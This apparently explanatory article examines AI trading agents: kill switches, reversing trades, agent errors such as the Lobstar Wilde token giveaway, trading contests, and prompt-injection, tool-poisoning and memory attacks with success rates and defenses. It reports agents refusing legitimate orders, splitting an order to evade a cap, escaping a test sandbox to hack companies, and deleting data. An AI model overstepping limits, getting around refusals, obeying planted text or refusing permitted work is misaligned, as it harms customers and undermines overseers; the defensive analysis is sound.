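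A stop also needs testing. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control." A customer could test this by having the agent place a limit order to buy one Ford share well below the market price, then disconnecting the agent. They could then check that the agent's next order fails and whether the first is still open.

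### Where the 72% figure comes from

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). It asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The headline of the American Banker article, which takes its figure from this survey, implies that nearly three-quarters of US banks lack kill switches or a way to report AI failures.

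Respondents chose among four areas. About 87 people (37.83%) chose "regulatory reporting for AI failures" and about 79 (34.35%) chose "model kill-switch protocols", together 72% of the answers. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

The 34% is the share of respondents who chose the kill switch as the weakest of four areas at their bank, so the share of banks without one could be higher or lower. A respondent whose bank has a well-tested switch could still choose it if the other three areas were stronger, and one whose bank has no switch might choose regulatory reporting because that was even worse. The survey also counted people rather than banks, and it covered AI in banking generally, not trading agents specifically.

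Some accounts of the survey result changed its meaning. In its press release of May 28, Wolters Kluwer (2026) first reported the areas in which banks were "least prepared", then said that 34.35% of respondents had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline applied the word "lack" to the full 72%, although the article described the question fairly accurately. Wang and Saxena then repeated the claim that 72% of US banks lack one or the other. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, correctly reported the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

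The survey is still evidence that many bankers consider these areas weak. To measure how many banks have a working kill switch, a survey would have to ask each bank whether it can stop every AI system it uses, how long that takes, and when it last tested the procedure.

### What the customer can undo

| What the agent did | How to reverse it | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placed an order that hasn't filled | Cancel it | Usually nothing |
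| Bought shares | Sell them | The spread and any fall in price |
| Bought goods with a card | Return them or dispute the charge | Some or all of the price if the merchant refuses |
| Sent cryptocurrency to another wallet | Ask the recipient to return it | Up to the full amount |

Selling shares doesn't cancel the purchase. A customer who wanted $200 of Ford and got $2,000 would have to sell the extra shares, about 140.6 of them. If the price had fallen from $12.80 to $12.60 by then, the customer would lose about $28. Mistaken cancellations are also final. B2BROKER's *Full-access safety*, a warning to users who connect agents to its trading platform, lists both filled and canceled orders as irreversible. The customer can place a new order, but the price may have moved.

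Exchanges void some trades as "clearly erroneous", but mainly when the price was far from the market price. An older Nasdaq guide cautioned that a firm might not get a trade voided just by saying it had entered the order by mistake. The agent bought at the market price of $12.80, so the trade would stand whatever the customer had intended.

During regular hours, even a bad price seldom qualifies a trade for review. Most listed US stocks trade within price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down, which are meant to prevent trades far from the recent price. The New York Stock Exchange, where Ford is listed, proposed narrowing its reviews during those hours because the bands already gave similar protection, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2022). Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* policy still allows reviews in some cases, including trades made when the bands weren't available or after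 a halt had begun.

Outside regular market hours, Nasdaq can cancel a trade in a stock priced at $25 or less only if the trade price differs from the last price by at least 20%. If an agent paid $15 for a Ford share that last traded at $12.80, the trade would stand, because the price would have to be at least $15.36 to qualify. Only Nasdaq's members and people associated with them can request a review, normally within 30 minutes of the trade. A customer would have to notice the problem and persuade the broker to file in that time.

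Many retail orders execute away from the exchanges, at trading firms that deal directly with brokers. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, covers those trades. FINRA uses the same thresholds but starts most reviews itself. A member firm can request a review if its own technology problem caused a trade outside the price bands, but that exception would be hard to apply to a customer's faulty agent.

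The exceptions are mainly for failures in the market itself. Markets Media reported one case in which the New York Stock Exchange opened trading in some stocks without their usual opening auctions, and some trades went through before the price bands took effect. The exchange then voided trades on its own initiative.

A card purchase is often easier to reverse than a trade because a shop may accept a return even when nothing is wrong with the product. Robinhood tells holders of its Platinum card that refunds come from the merchant and can take up to 15 business days. Deleting the agent's virtual card helps prevent further charges but doesn't refund earlier ones. Customers can dispute charges on the Gold card, which the agent's virtual card belongs to. They may have a stronger case if a shop never delivers than if it delivers what the agent ordered, since Robinhood holds customers responsible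 for purchases made under their instructions.

A mistaken cryptocurrency trade is easier to correct than a mistaken transfer. If the agent buys the wrong coin in a brokerage account, the customer can sell it, as with shares. Once the blockchain confirms a transfer to an outside wallet, the sender generally can't reverse it. If the coins reach an exchange, the exchange may be able to freeze them, and some issuers of dollar-linked coins can freeze their own coins. Both depend on someone acting before the recipient moves the coins again.

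## Mistakes by agents that act without review

An agent that trades without review can make costly mistakes even when nobody is trying to trick it. The table gives an example of each main kind of mistake, using a Ford share price of $12.80.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Misreading an instruction | A customer who owns $1,000 of Ford writes "sell down to $200". The agent sells $200 of stock instead of $800. |
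| Using the wrong quantity or unit | The customer writes "buy 200 of Ford", meaning dollars. The agent buys 200 shares for $2,560. |
| Relying on stale or invented data | The agent takes a price of $10 from its training data and orders 20 shares to spend $200. They cost $256. |
| Losing track of earlier actions | The agent makes its weekly $200 purchase and its conversation crashes. A new session makes the purchase again. |
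| Going past what the user allowed | A $300 cap on each order blocks a $500 purchase. The agent sends two orders for $250. |

A fresh quote would prevent the $56 overspend, and checking recent orders would reveal the repeated purchase. The misread sale is harder to catch because selling $200 of Ford is a normal order. Better data wouldn't have prevented the split order, because the agent received a clear refusal and found a way around it.

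Models are known to give investment advice based on outdated data. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on stock market predictions, using prompts that ranged from a simple question to a request for step-by-step reasoning. It found recurring failures, including financial misconceptions, carryover errors and reliance on outdated or invented information. Someone reading that advice can look up a suspicious figure before buying, but an agent acting without review places the order before anyone can check it.

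### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

On February 20, 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He named the agent Lobstar Wilde, gave it an account on the social network X, and let it trade and send money without his approval. According to ForkLog (2026), he told it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million.

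Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's honor and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. When someone on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, send that person the tokens and post something mocking about them.

On February 22, a user asked an agent for 4 SOL, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire LOBSTAR holding of about 52 million tokens.

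Pash at first suspected prompt injection or some other attack. In the account he published as pashpashpash, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he traces the transfer to a crash earlier that day:

1. The agent's conversation came to include a tool call with a name longer than the model provider's limit of 200 characters. The provider then rejected every request that contained the conversation.
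2. Pash started a new session. OpenClaw, the framework he used, normally prompts the model to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation. It had no such step before a crash.
3. The agent still had the files that described its personality and tools, and it read logs of the old conversation to learn what it had been doing. It recovered the habit of buying and sending tokens, but not the fact that the wallet already held 52 million of them.
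4. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

The agent got the quantity wrong because it had lost its memory. In Pash's account, it interpreted the request well enough but had wrong information about its own wallet. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) instead describes the case as an agent misreading a plain-language instruction.

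According to ForkLog, an X user suggested that the agent may have meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 52.439 million because it misread a number from the wallet's software. However, the transfer took every LOBSTAR token in the wallet, which would be expected if Pash's explanation is right but would be a coincidence if the cause was a misplaced decimal point.

Pash has still given the only first-hand account of the cause. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that some traders wondered whether the episode was a publicity stunt. The attention helped the agent, which earned fees whenever people traded LOBSTAR. By the end of the weekend, its wallet held more than $300,000.

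### What the mistake cost

Reports of the case give very different amounts, mostly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $4 | What the agent posted that it had meant to send |
| $300 to $320 | The value of the 4 SOL, and roughly what the agent spent on new tokens |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got for the tokens |
| About $250,000 | The tokens' value at the market price when the agent sent them |
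| $420,000 to $450,000 | Most later valuations of the same tokens |
| Almost $550,000 | SolanaFloor's valuation when it published its article |

SolanaFloor reports that the transfer was worth $441,000 when it was made, and Pash uses a similar figure. However, the agent's own post that day mentioned "a quarter million dollars", and both ForkLog and Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, date the higher values to after the price rose. The $441,000 figure is therefore probably based on a later price.

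$40,000 is a better estimate of what the agent gave away than the tokens' quoted value of $250,000, which nobody could have got in cash that day. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes, and selling 5% of the entire supply so quickly pushed the price down until he got only 16% of the quoted value. Pash would have had the same difficulty selling in a hurry. The lower figure is still about 125 times the tip the agent intended.

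### Which control would have stopped the transfer

A hard limit of $500 per transfer, enforced by code outside the model, would have been enough to stop the agent from sending the 52 million tokens while still letting it tip strangers. The code could also have taken the quantity from the purchase receipt, so that the model never had to supply a number.

The main protection for agent accounts at brokers is keeping a small balance, which would have worked less well here. Pash had limited his own stake to $50,000, but strangers then sent the wallet tokens worth several times as much. A person asked to approve the transfer would probably have noticed that it was for the entire balance, but Pash wanted an agent that acted alone.

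He suggests checking the balance before and after each transaction. That would have revealed the mistake if the model had run the check and interpreted the result correctly. According to SolanaFloor, Pash had also argued that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do. A transfer limit fits that view because it restricts the wallet without adding to the agent's instructions.

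An agent at Robinhood couldn't make this exact mistake, because it can't send crypto out of the account, but it could make a similar one with shares. Suppose a customer who already owns 100 Ford shares in the agent account tells the agent to buy ten more and sell those ten at the close. If the session restarts between the two trades, the agent might find 110 shares, assume it bought them all that morning, and sell everything. The customer could buy the shares back, but might pay a higher price and owe tax on the sale.

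### Language models trading with real money

The Lobstar Wilde case provides little evidence about whether models can trade profitably. The best-known test of that is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI lab Nof1. Nof1 asks in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* whether a model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance" and no training for the task.

The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on November 3, 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and the same prompt. They traded six cryptocurrencies, AI World reports, and could bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

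| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts OpenAI's loss at 63% instead of 59%, perhaps because the two outlets took their figures at different times.

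Some of the losses came from trading too much. Protos cites Nof1's observation that trading costs dominated the early results.

The next round, Season 1.5, moved to US shares and ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025. The student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* lists eight models and a starting sum of $10,000. Aigazine gives the total as $320,000, which implies four accounts per model. Grok 4.20 won, with $14,673 in its best account and an average of $11,139 shortly after the official finish. Most of the other models lost money.

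The two leaders from the first season did badly in the second. Qwen3 Max averaged $5,953 and DeepSeek $5,940, so each lost about 40%, according to Aigazine. GPT-5.1, the successor to the model that had come last, did better than either with $8,912. Luck and the change of market may each explain some of this.

### How little a two-week contest can prove

Two profitable models out of six is about what one would expect from chance. If six traders each had an even chance of making money, and their results were independent, at least two would make money 89% of the time.

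It takes far longer than two weeks to tell a good trader from a lucky one. Suppose a trader beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, but the gap varies by about 20 points from year to year. After T years, the expected lead is 10T points and the typical random variation is 20√T. It takes 16 years for the expected lead to reach twice the random variation, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Few traders are that good, and most AI models go out of use within two years.

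Nof1 also found that small changes to the prompt affected what the models did, so a result applies only to a particular model and prompt together. Its founder, Jay Azhang, said in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models don't handle series of numbers over time very well, "but that's all the context we gave them." An agent that also reads news and company filings might do better. Azhang planned to make later rounds more statistically rigorous.

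Other public trials are also inconclusive. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by magis, reviews several and finds their results indistinguishable from random. As the title suggests, anyone with a profitable system has a good reason to keep quiet about it, which biases this evidence. People who get lucky like to post their returns, which biases it in the other direction.

Robinhood has far more data than any contest. On its July earnings call, an analyst asked how customers' agents had performed as investors. Tenev gave the number of accounts and the products agents could trade, but no returns, according to Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The Information reported that some customers were setting agents against each other, or against their own stock picks, to see which did best. Those comparisons have the same problem as Alpha Arena unless they run for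 years.

### Losing money and breaking rules

A poor return isn't evidence of unsafe conduct. Nof1 asked its models to trade volatile cryptocurrencies on their own, so a model that lost half its money may have followed its instructions. An agent that buys options after the customer said "shares only" has acted unsafely, even if it makes $300.

A bad result is easy to confuse with a broken rule when an agent loses everything. ForkLog reports that an entrepreneur, Kevin Xu, gave an agent a portfolio and told it to earn $1 million. The agent tried 25 strategies and lost the whole portfolio. A target like that strongly encourages huge risks, and the report doesn't mention any rule that the agent broke.

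Account balances can't show whether an agent stayed within its limits. To measure that, an organizer would have to count the orders that broke a rule, exceeded a stated amount or contradicted the agent's own plan, including the profitable ones. Customers could do the same with their agents' order histories. A customer who checks only whether the account is up would probably miss the options trade that made $300, and might not learn that the agent makes such trades until one loses that much.

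### Agents that got around their restrictions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on some of its most advanced models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The agent was working on a benchmark that tests hacking skill, and nobody had asked it to attack a real company.

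In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objected to the word "rogue". He said the agent was pursuing the task it had received, and its way out "was to cheat, basically." The distinction matters for prevention because an agent can cause this kind of damage while trying to complete a legitimate task, though it makes little difference to the owner of the system the agent broke into.

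More details emerged over the following weeks:

- The agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report that Moon (2026) covers in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.
- It had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).
- Unauthorized message boards were central to the breach, OpenAI revealed in late August. It called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*).
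- In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI didn't disclose this for weeks, and described it as a "misalignment" (Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*).

The Hugging Face agent was taking a hacking test, which is very different from routine office work. Anthropic has described agents overreaching in more ordinary settings, including the real cases it used to test Claude Code's automated check. In one incident it described, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared code store.

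404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* describes a case outside programming. Meta's director of alignment, whose job is to keep AI systems acting as people intend, had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox. She called it a "rookie mistake". Someone with less expertise might not have stopped it.

### What this means for an agent with a brokerage account

None of these incidents involved a brokerage account. They also don't show how often an agent with one would exceed its instructions, because companies disclose failures without saying how many similar runs went well. The hacking test rewarded the skills that made the escape possible, whereas an agent buying $200 of Ford stock has little reason to break into other systems.

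An agent's tools also affect how easily it can get around a refused order. If it can reach the broker only through the broker's MCP server, it has few ways to do so, but if it also has a browser and saved passwords, it could try to place the order on the broker's website.

The incidents weaken the case for relying on instructions alone. An agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its goal, as in the example of the $500 purchase split in two. To hold, a restriction has to cover the other routes to the same result, which is another reason to pair a cap on each order with a running total.

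A week passed before OpenAI noticed its agent, which also shows the risk of supervising an agent by checking in occasionally. An automation that runs once a minute has 1,950 chances to trade in a normal US trading week, so a customer who looks at the account on Fridays is relying almost entirely on the limits set beforehand.

### When the model won't trade

Agents can also fail by refusing legitimate orders. Tenev said on the July call that models often aren't used to trading, so "sometimes they'll fight you". He said a model might answer that it doesn't really want to trade, and that customers "have to work hard" to get it to do what they ask. He added that Robinhood was working on the problem.

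A refusal can cost as much as a bad order. Suppose a customer with 100 Ford shares tells the agent to sell them at $12.80 after bad news, and the agent warns against timing the market instead of placing the order. If the customer doesn't see the reply for an hour and the price drops to $12.30, the delay costs $50. Refusing halfway through a task can be worse. If a customer asks an agent to sell Ford shares and buy General Motors, and the agent declines the purchase after making the sale, the customer is left with neither stock.

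Tenev gave no figures, so it's unclear how common this is or whether newer models do it less. Robinhood also has a financial interest in fewer refusals because it earned most of its first-quarter revenue from customers' trading, The Information reports. Some apparent resistance may be useful, such as asking whether "200" means dollars or shares.

Customers who get tired of arguing may tell the agent never to question an order. This could stop the unwanted lectures, but it could also remove the question that would have prevented a $2,560 purchase. A narrower instruction is safer, such as letting the agent sell Ford shares without discussion but having it ask whenever an amount is ambiguous. A fair comparison of agents counts both wrongly refused and wrongly placed orders, because a model can get a perfect score on the first measure by always trading and on the second by never trading.

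### Do people make fewer mistakes?

People also buy the wrong stock, type an extra zero and forget orders they have already placed. Conventional software can fail too, as it did at Knight Capital. A list of agents' mistakes is a poor argument against using them if they make fewer mistakes than customers placing their own orders.

That is a fair reply, but nobody seems to have published the numbers needed to test it. Agents probably avoid some human errors, such as mistyping a ticker they have just looked up. They also make errors that a person would find bizarre, such as giving away 52 million tokens because they had forgotten owning them.

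A broker could compare the errors in orders placed by hand with those in orders placed through an agent. It would recruit customers, have each write down exactly what they wanted to buy or sell, and randomly assign them to place the order by hand or instruct an agent. Both groups would have the same account limits. The broker would compare each completed order with what the customer had written down and record the size of any discrepancy, how long the customer took to notice it, and what it cost to fix. Orders that should have gone through but didn't would also count as errors.

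If people got one order in 1,000 wrong and agents got two, the study would need roughly 23,500 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeat orders from the same customer would raise that number, because they provide less information than orders from different customers. A broker with as many agent accounts as Robinhood could probably collect enough orders.

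Error rates per order aren't enough to compare agents with people, because agents may trade much more often. An agent with half a person's error rate that places ten times as many orders makes five times as many mistakes. An average can also obscure rare, large losses. Ten $20 errors cost less than one $2,000 error, and a study of 47,000 orders could easily miss a failure that happens once in a million orders. A broker would learn more about rare, very large mistakes by deliberately crashing sessions, feeding agents old prices and withholding confirmations in a simulated account, then checking whether its limits held.

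## Manipulating an agent through what it reads and the tools it uses

An agent's error rate on ordinary orders is a poor guide to how it will behave when someone is trying to trick it, because an attacker can try many texts, keep the one that works, and reuse it on other agents.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The instructions, messages, tool descriptions and tool results in each request reach the model as one long text. Markers show where each part begins, and AI companies train models to give a customer's instructions more weight than a web page, but this training only creates a tendency. No separate mechanism keeps a sentence in a tool result from affecting the next tool call, and an agent that couldn't act on tool results would be useless.

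In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it and mistake it for instructions. The attacker can write to the agent in its own conversation (direct injection) or plant the text in a web page, email, document or tool result (indirect injection). Indirect injection is the bigger concern for a brokerage agent, because usually only the customer writes to it directly.

A false news report can manipulate an agent without containing any instructions. An agent that acts on the report is doing its job, but with the wrong facts. Wang and Saxena (2026) call this information injection in *Fake News, Real Crashes*.

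Suppose a customer tells an agent to read the news about Ford and buy $200 of the stock if the outlook is good. A planted passage could lead to a different order as follows:

| Step | What happens | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker plants text aimed at agents on a public page | The site's moderators |
| 2 | The agent's search tool returns the page | A list of approved sources |
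| 3 | The platform adds the page to the model's input | A filter that looks for injected instructions |
| 4 | The model returns a call to buy a different stock | A second model that compares the call with the customer's request |
| 5 | The platform forwards the order | A whitelist, an order cap or an approval gate |
| 6 | The broker executes the order | The account balance, if it is too small |

The call in step 4 has a valid format and arrives with the customer's access token, so the broker can't tell that a stranger's text prompted it.

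### Five kinds of threat and twelve paths between them

Mao and colleagues sort the threats to agents that handle money into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent integrity | Someone corrupts the agent's decisions, for example with a planted passage |
| Transaction authorization | The agent makes a payment that its owner didn't want and nothing outside the model stops |
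| Inter-agent trust | Another agent lies about its identity or talks the customer's agent into a bad price |
| Market manipulation | Someone uses agents, or false signals aimed at them, to move prices |
| Regulatory compliance | An agent splits up payments so that each stays below a reporting threshold |

One paper's main concern is attacks that cross from one layer of a system to another, and it describes twelve such paths. One of them, prompt-to-transaction, runs from the model to a payment. Suppose an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet reads a token description containing planted instructions to send money to an attacker. The model returns a payment call, the wallet software signs it because the agent has permission to pay, and the blockchain accepts the valid signature. The attacker receives the money even though the wallet and the blockchain both worked as designed.

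The evidence for the twelve paths varies widely. Mao and colleagues count a source as direct support if it contains a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. They list at least one such source for every path, but some are weak.

| Strength of evidence | Paths |
|---|---|
| Strongest; also the most immediate risks, in the paper's view | Planted text triggers a payment; a tool's false data misleads the model; a tool changes a transaction after the model has decided; a bad plugin or other component alters transactions |
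| Some direct support | Planted text gets the agent to misuse its private key; another agent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation; a price feed drifts slowly away from the truth; fake identities build up trust and then manipulate a market; split payments avoid reporting rules |
| Mostly conjectural | Gaps in regulation let agents launder money; a hidden flaw in the model defeats a spending check; evaluators conspire to release money from escrow |

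The paper is inconsistent about the last row. One passage calls all three paths speculative, but a later one calls only the first two speculative. The direct support for the escrow path is two documents that describe how escrow protocols work, and neither is evidence of an attack. The paper also counts Model Context Protocol documentation as direct support for two of the strongest paths, although both have other sources.

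### Web pages, emails and messages

The most dependable controls on planted text work even if no one recognizes it. If the customer has limited the agent to Ford shares, a planted passage can't make it buy anything else. A $500 balance also caps the loss. Filters are less reliable and can also remove real news. Mao and colleagues give the example of a headline about a "crash", which a filter might block as suspicious just when the agent needs it.

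Even with a whitelist and a small balance, an attacker could get the agent to buy or sell Ford at a bad time. The customer's information is also at risk if the agent can read all of their accounts and contact outside websites. A trading limit wouldn't stop such an agent from sending out a list of the customer's holdings.

### Tool descriptions and plugins

A tool's description is also text that the model reads. A malicious plugin could use a misleading description to make the model choose it over a genuine tool or change how the model uses other tools. Reviewing a plugin before installing it gives only limited protection, because the plugin's author can change a description later and MCP clients reload the list of tools.

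*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested a related attack in a simulation. A fake MCP server replaced an agent's price and news tools and behaved normally until a set date. It then reported that Microsoft had fallen to $200 and Apple to $100, about 60% below their real prices. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. When the server reported a recovery the next day, the agent sold everything. A day later it made no trades because it mistakenly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio.

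The best protection here is to take prices from the broker and use limit orders. An order to buy Microsoft at no more than $200 wouldn't have filled, because the real price was above $500. If a plugin changes the order after the model decides, better data won't help, and software has to compare the order that reaches the broker with the one the model proposed. The customer is still exposed to false information that the broker can't check, such as a plugin's summary of a company's accounts.

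### Stored memory

Planted text in a web page normally affects only the conversation in which the agent reads it. But if the text leads the agent to save a false note, the effect can last for months. For example, after reading a page in March, the agent might save a note that the customer has approved larger trades. It might then act on that note in June, when nothing it is reading looks suspicious.

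Mao and colleagues describe two other ways to attack an agent's memory. An attacker can craft a false note so that the agent's search ranks it above genuine ones, or exploit a note that is no longer true. They recommend restricting what can write to memory, recording the source of each note, and giving notes an expiry date.

A platform can also avoid using memory for facts that are recorded elsewhere. The broker has a record of how many Ford shares the customer owns and whether approvals are on, so the agent should check the broker's records each time. Preferences such as "I like car makers" may exist only in the agent's memory, so the customer has to read the memory file to catch a false one.

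### Stolen or over-broad credentials

An agent that can see a password or key can also leak it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a comment planted in a program gets an agent to upload a private key used to log in to other computers. An attacker who stole a broker's access token this way could send orders straight to the broker, without tricking the agent again or passing the platform's checks.

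The main protection is to keep credentials out of the model's input, for example by having a gateway hold them. Narrow scopes and quick revocation limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. But an agent can still misuse a credential it can't see, because its tool calls carry the customer's authority. For a crypto wallet, Mao and colleagues recommend separating the model from the software that signs transactions and having that software enforce spending limits.

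### How often attacks succeed

In one of the largest recent tests, Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 realistic computing tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a website, and planted malicious instructions in files, command output and other material the agents would come across. Each agent worked in an isolated test environment. An attack counted as a success only if it influenced what the agent did, not if the agent merely mentioned the planted text.

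The results covered 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without added defenses. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when a model judged the runs, and 15.4% when fixed software checks did. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also much older and smaller ones, so the average overstates the risk for a customer using a leading model.

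The test also compared defenses. Separate models that screen for unsafe text did little to stop attacks. In a subset of runs where attacks were especially effective, about 44% still succeeded despite the screening. Adding warnings and rules to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but it made some models worse at their legitimate tasks.

AI companies' figures for newer models are lower:

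| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection, OpenAI's figure | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios with a browser agent | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The first figure comes from Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, and the next two from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd. The Decoder reported the last two from Anthropic's documentation. Opus 5 has three different scores because the tests differ, so scores from different tests can't show which of two models is safer.

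GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each resisted 99.99% of direct injections, so indirect attacks are now the harder problem for both. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had "saturated" commonly used tests, meaning the tests had become too easy to measure further progress. The company trained another model to search for new attacks.

Determined attackers still manage to manipulate agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the US and UK. Participants defeated all 13 models across 41 scenarios, with more than 8,000 successful attacks, according to Nguyen and colleagues. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful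 attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Older scores and repeated attempts

Success rates were much higher a year ago, but the older figures show the effect of repeated attempts. In Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

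If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

That gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured figure, and 99% for a hundred, which is higher than the measured figure. The gap suggests that some attacks consistently failed, however often the attacker tried. A single-attempt score therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from it in this way can overstate that risk.

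An agent's vulnerability also depends on the setting it works in. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. These scores are now out of date, but customers choosing between a broker's official connection and a browser agent should still look for test results from the setting they plan to use.

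### Trading systems given altered headlines

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured what an attack does to an investment account, which none of those tests did. They simulated 14 months of trading by a system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of the headlines. On a single day, they altered headlines in ways a person wouldn't notice. One method replaced letters in a company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet, so that the system failed to connect the story with the stock. The other added invisible text that reversed the story's tone.

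FinBERT, a small model built for financial text, misread 99% of the headlines with look-alike letters and 67% of those with hidden text. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the one-day attack cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.7 points in the worst case. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have noticed the attack. Ordinary software can prevent both tricks by standardizing the letters and removing invisible text before the model reads the headlines.

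This system followed fixed steps and used the language model only to score headlines. Yan and colleagues tested both that kind of system and agents that choose their own tools. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US technology and other Nasdaq stocks over a simulated October. The table shows total returns without and with each attack:

| What the researchers altered | Agent that chose its own tools | System with fixed steps |
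|---|---|---|
| News, replaced with false stories | 11.6% → 5.3% | 5.8% with the attack; no matching baseline |
| Instructions, with their meaning reversed | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Saved trading records | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Reports of current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

A difference of a few points over one month could be luck, but the 61% loss has a clear cause. The altered reports always showed that the system owned shares of a stock, so it kept selling them. Because the simulation allowed short selling, these sales built up into a huge bet against a rising market. A broker that bans short selling, as Interactive Brokers does in its AI Partition, would have rejected those orders once the real shares were gone.

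The same attack raised the other agent's return. The altered reports falsely showed that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying, and the price happened to rise. A customer who looked only at the balance would have been pleased and would not have known that the agent had false information about its holdings.

Reversed instructions also increased that agent's trades from 47 to 391. The simulation didn't charge for trading, so the loss in a real account would probably have been greater.

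### False news worked better than planted instructions

Wang and Saxena compared planted instructions with false news in about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model. They counted an attack as successful if it changed what the agent would otherwise have done. Planted instructions succeeded 14% of the time and false news 62%. Some planted instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have, but excluding these raised the success rate for planted instructions only to 16%.

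Two short false reports fooled the agent every time on all 15 stocks. The agent responded mainly to superficial signs of credibility, and one claim that had always worked stopped working when the researchers removed those signs. Real breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that looks only at the text can't reliably separate real news from false reports. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't weaken the attack.

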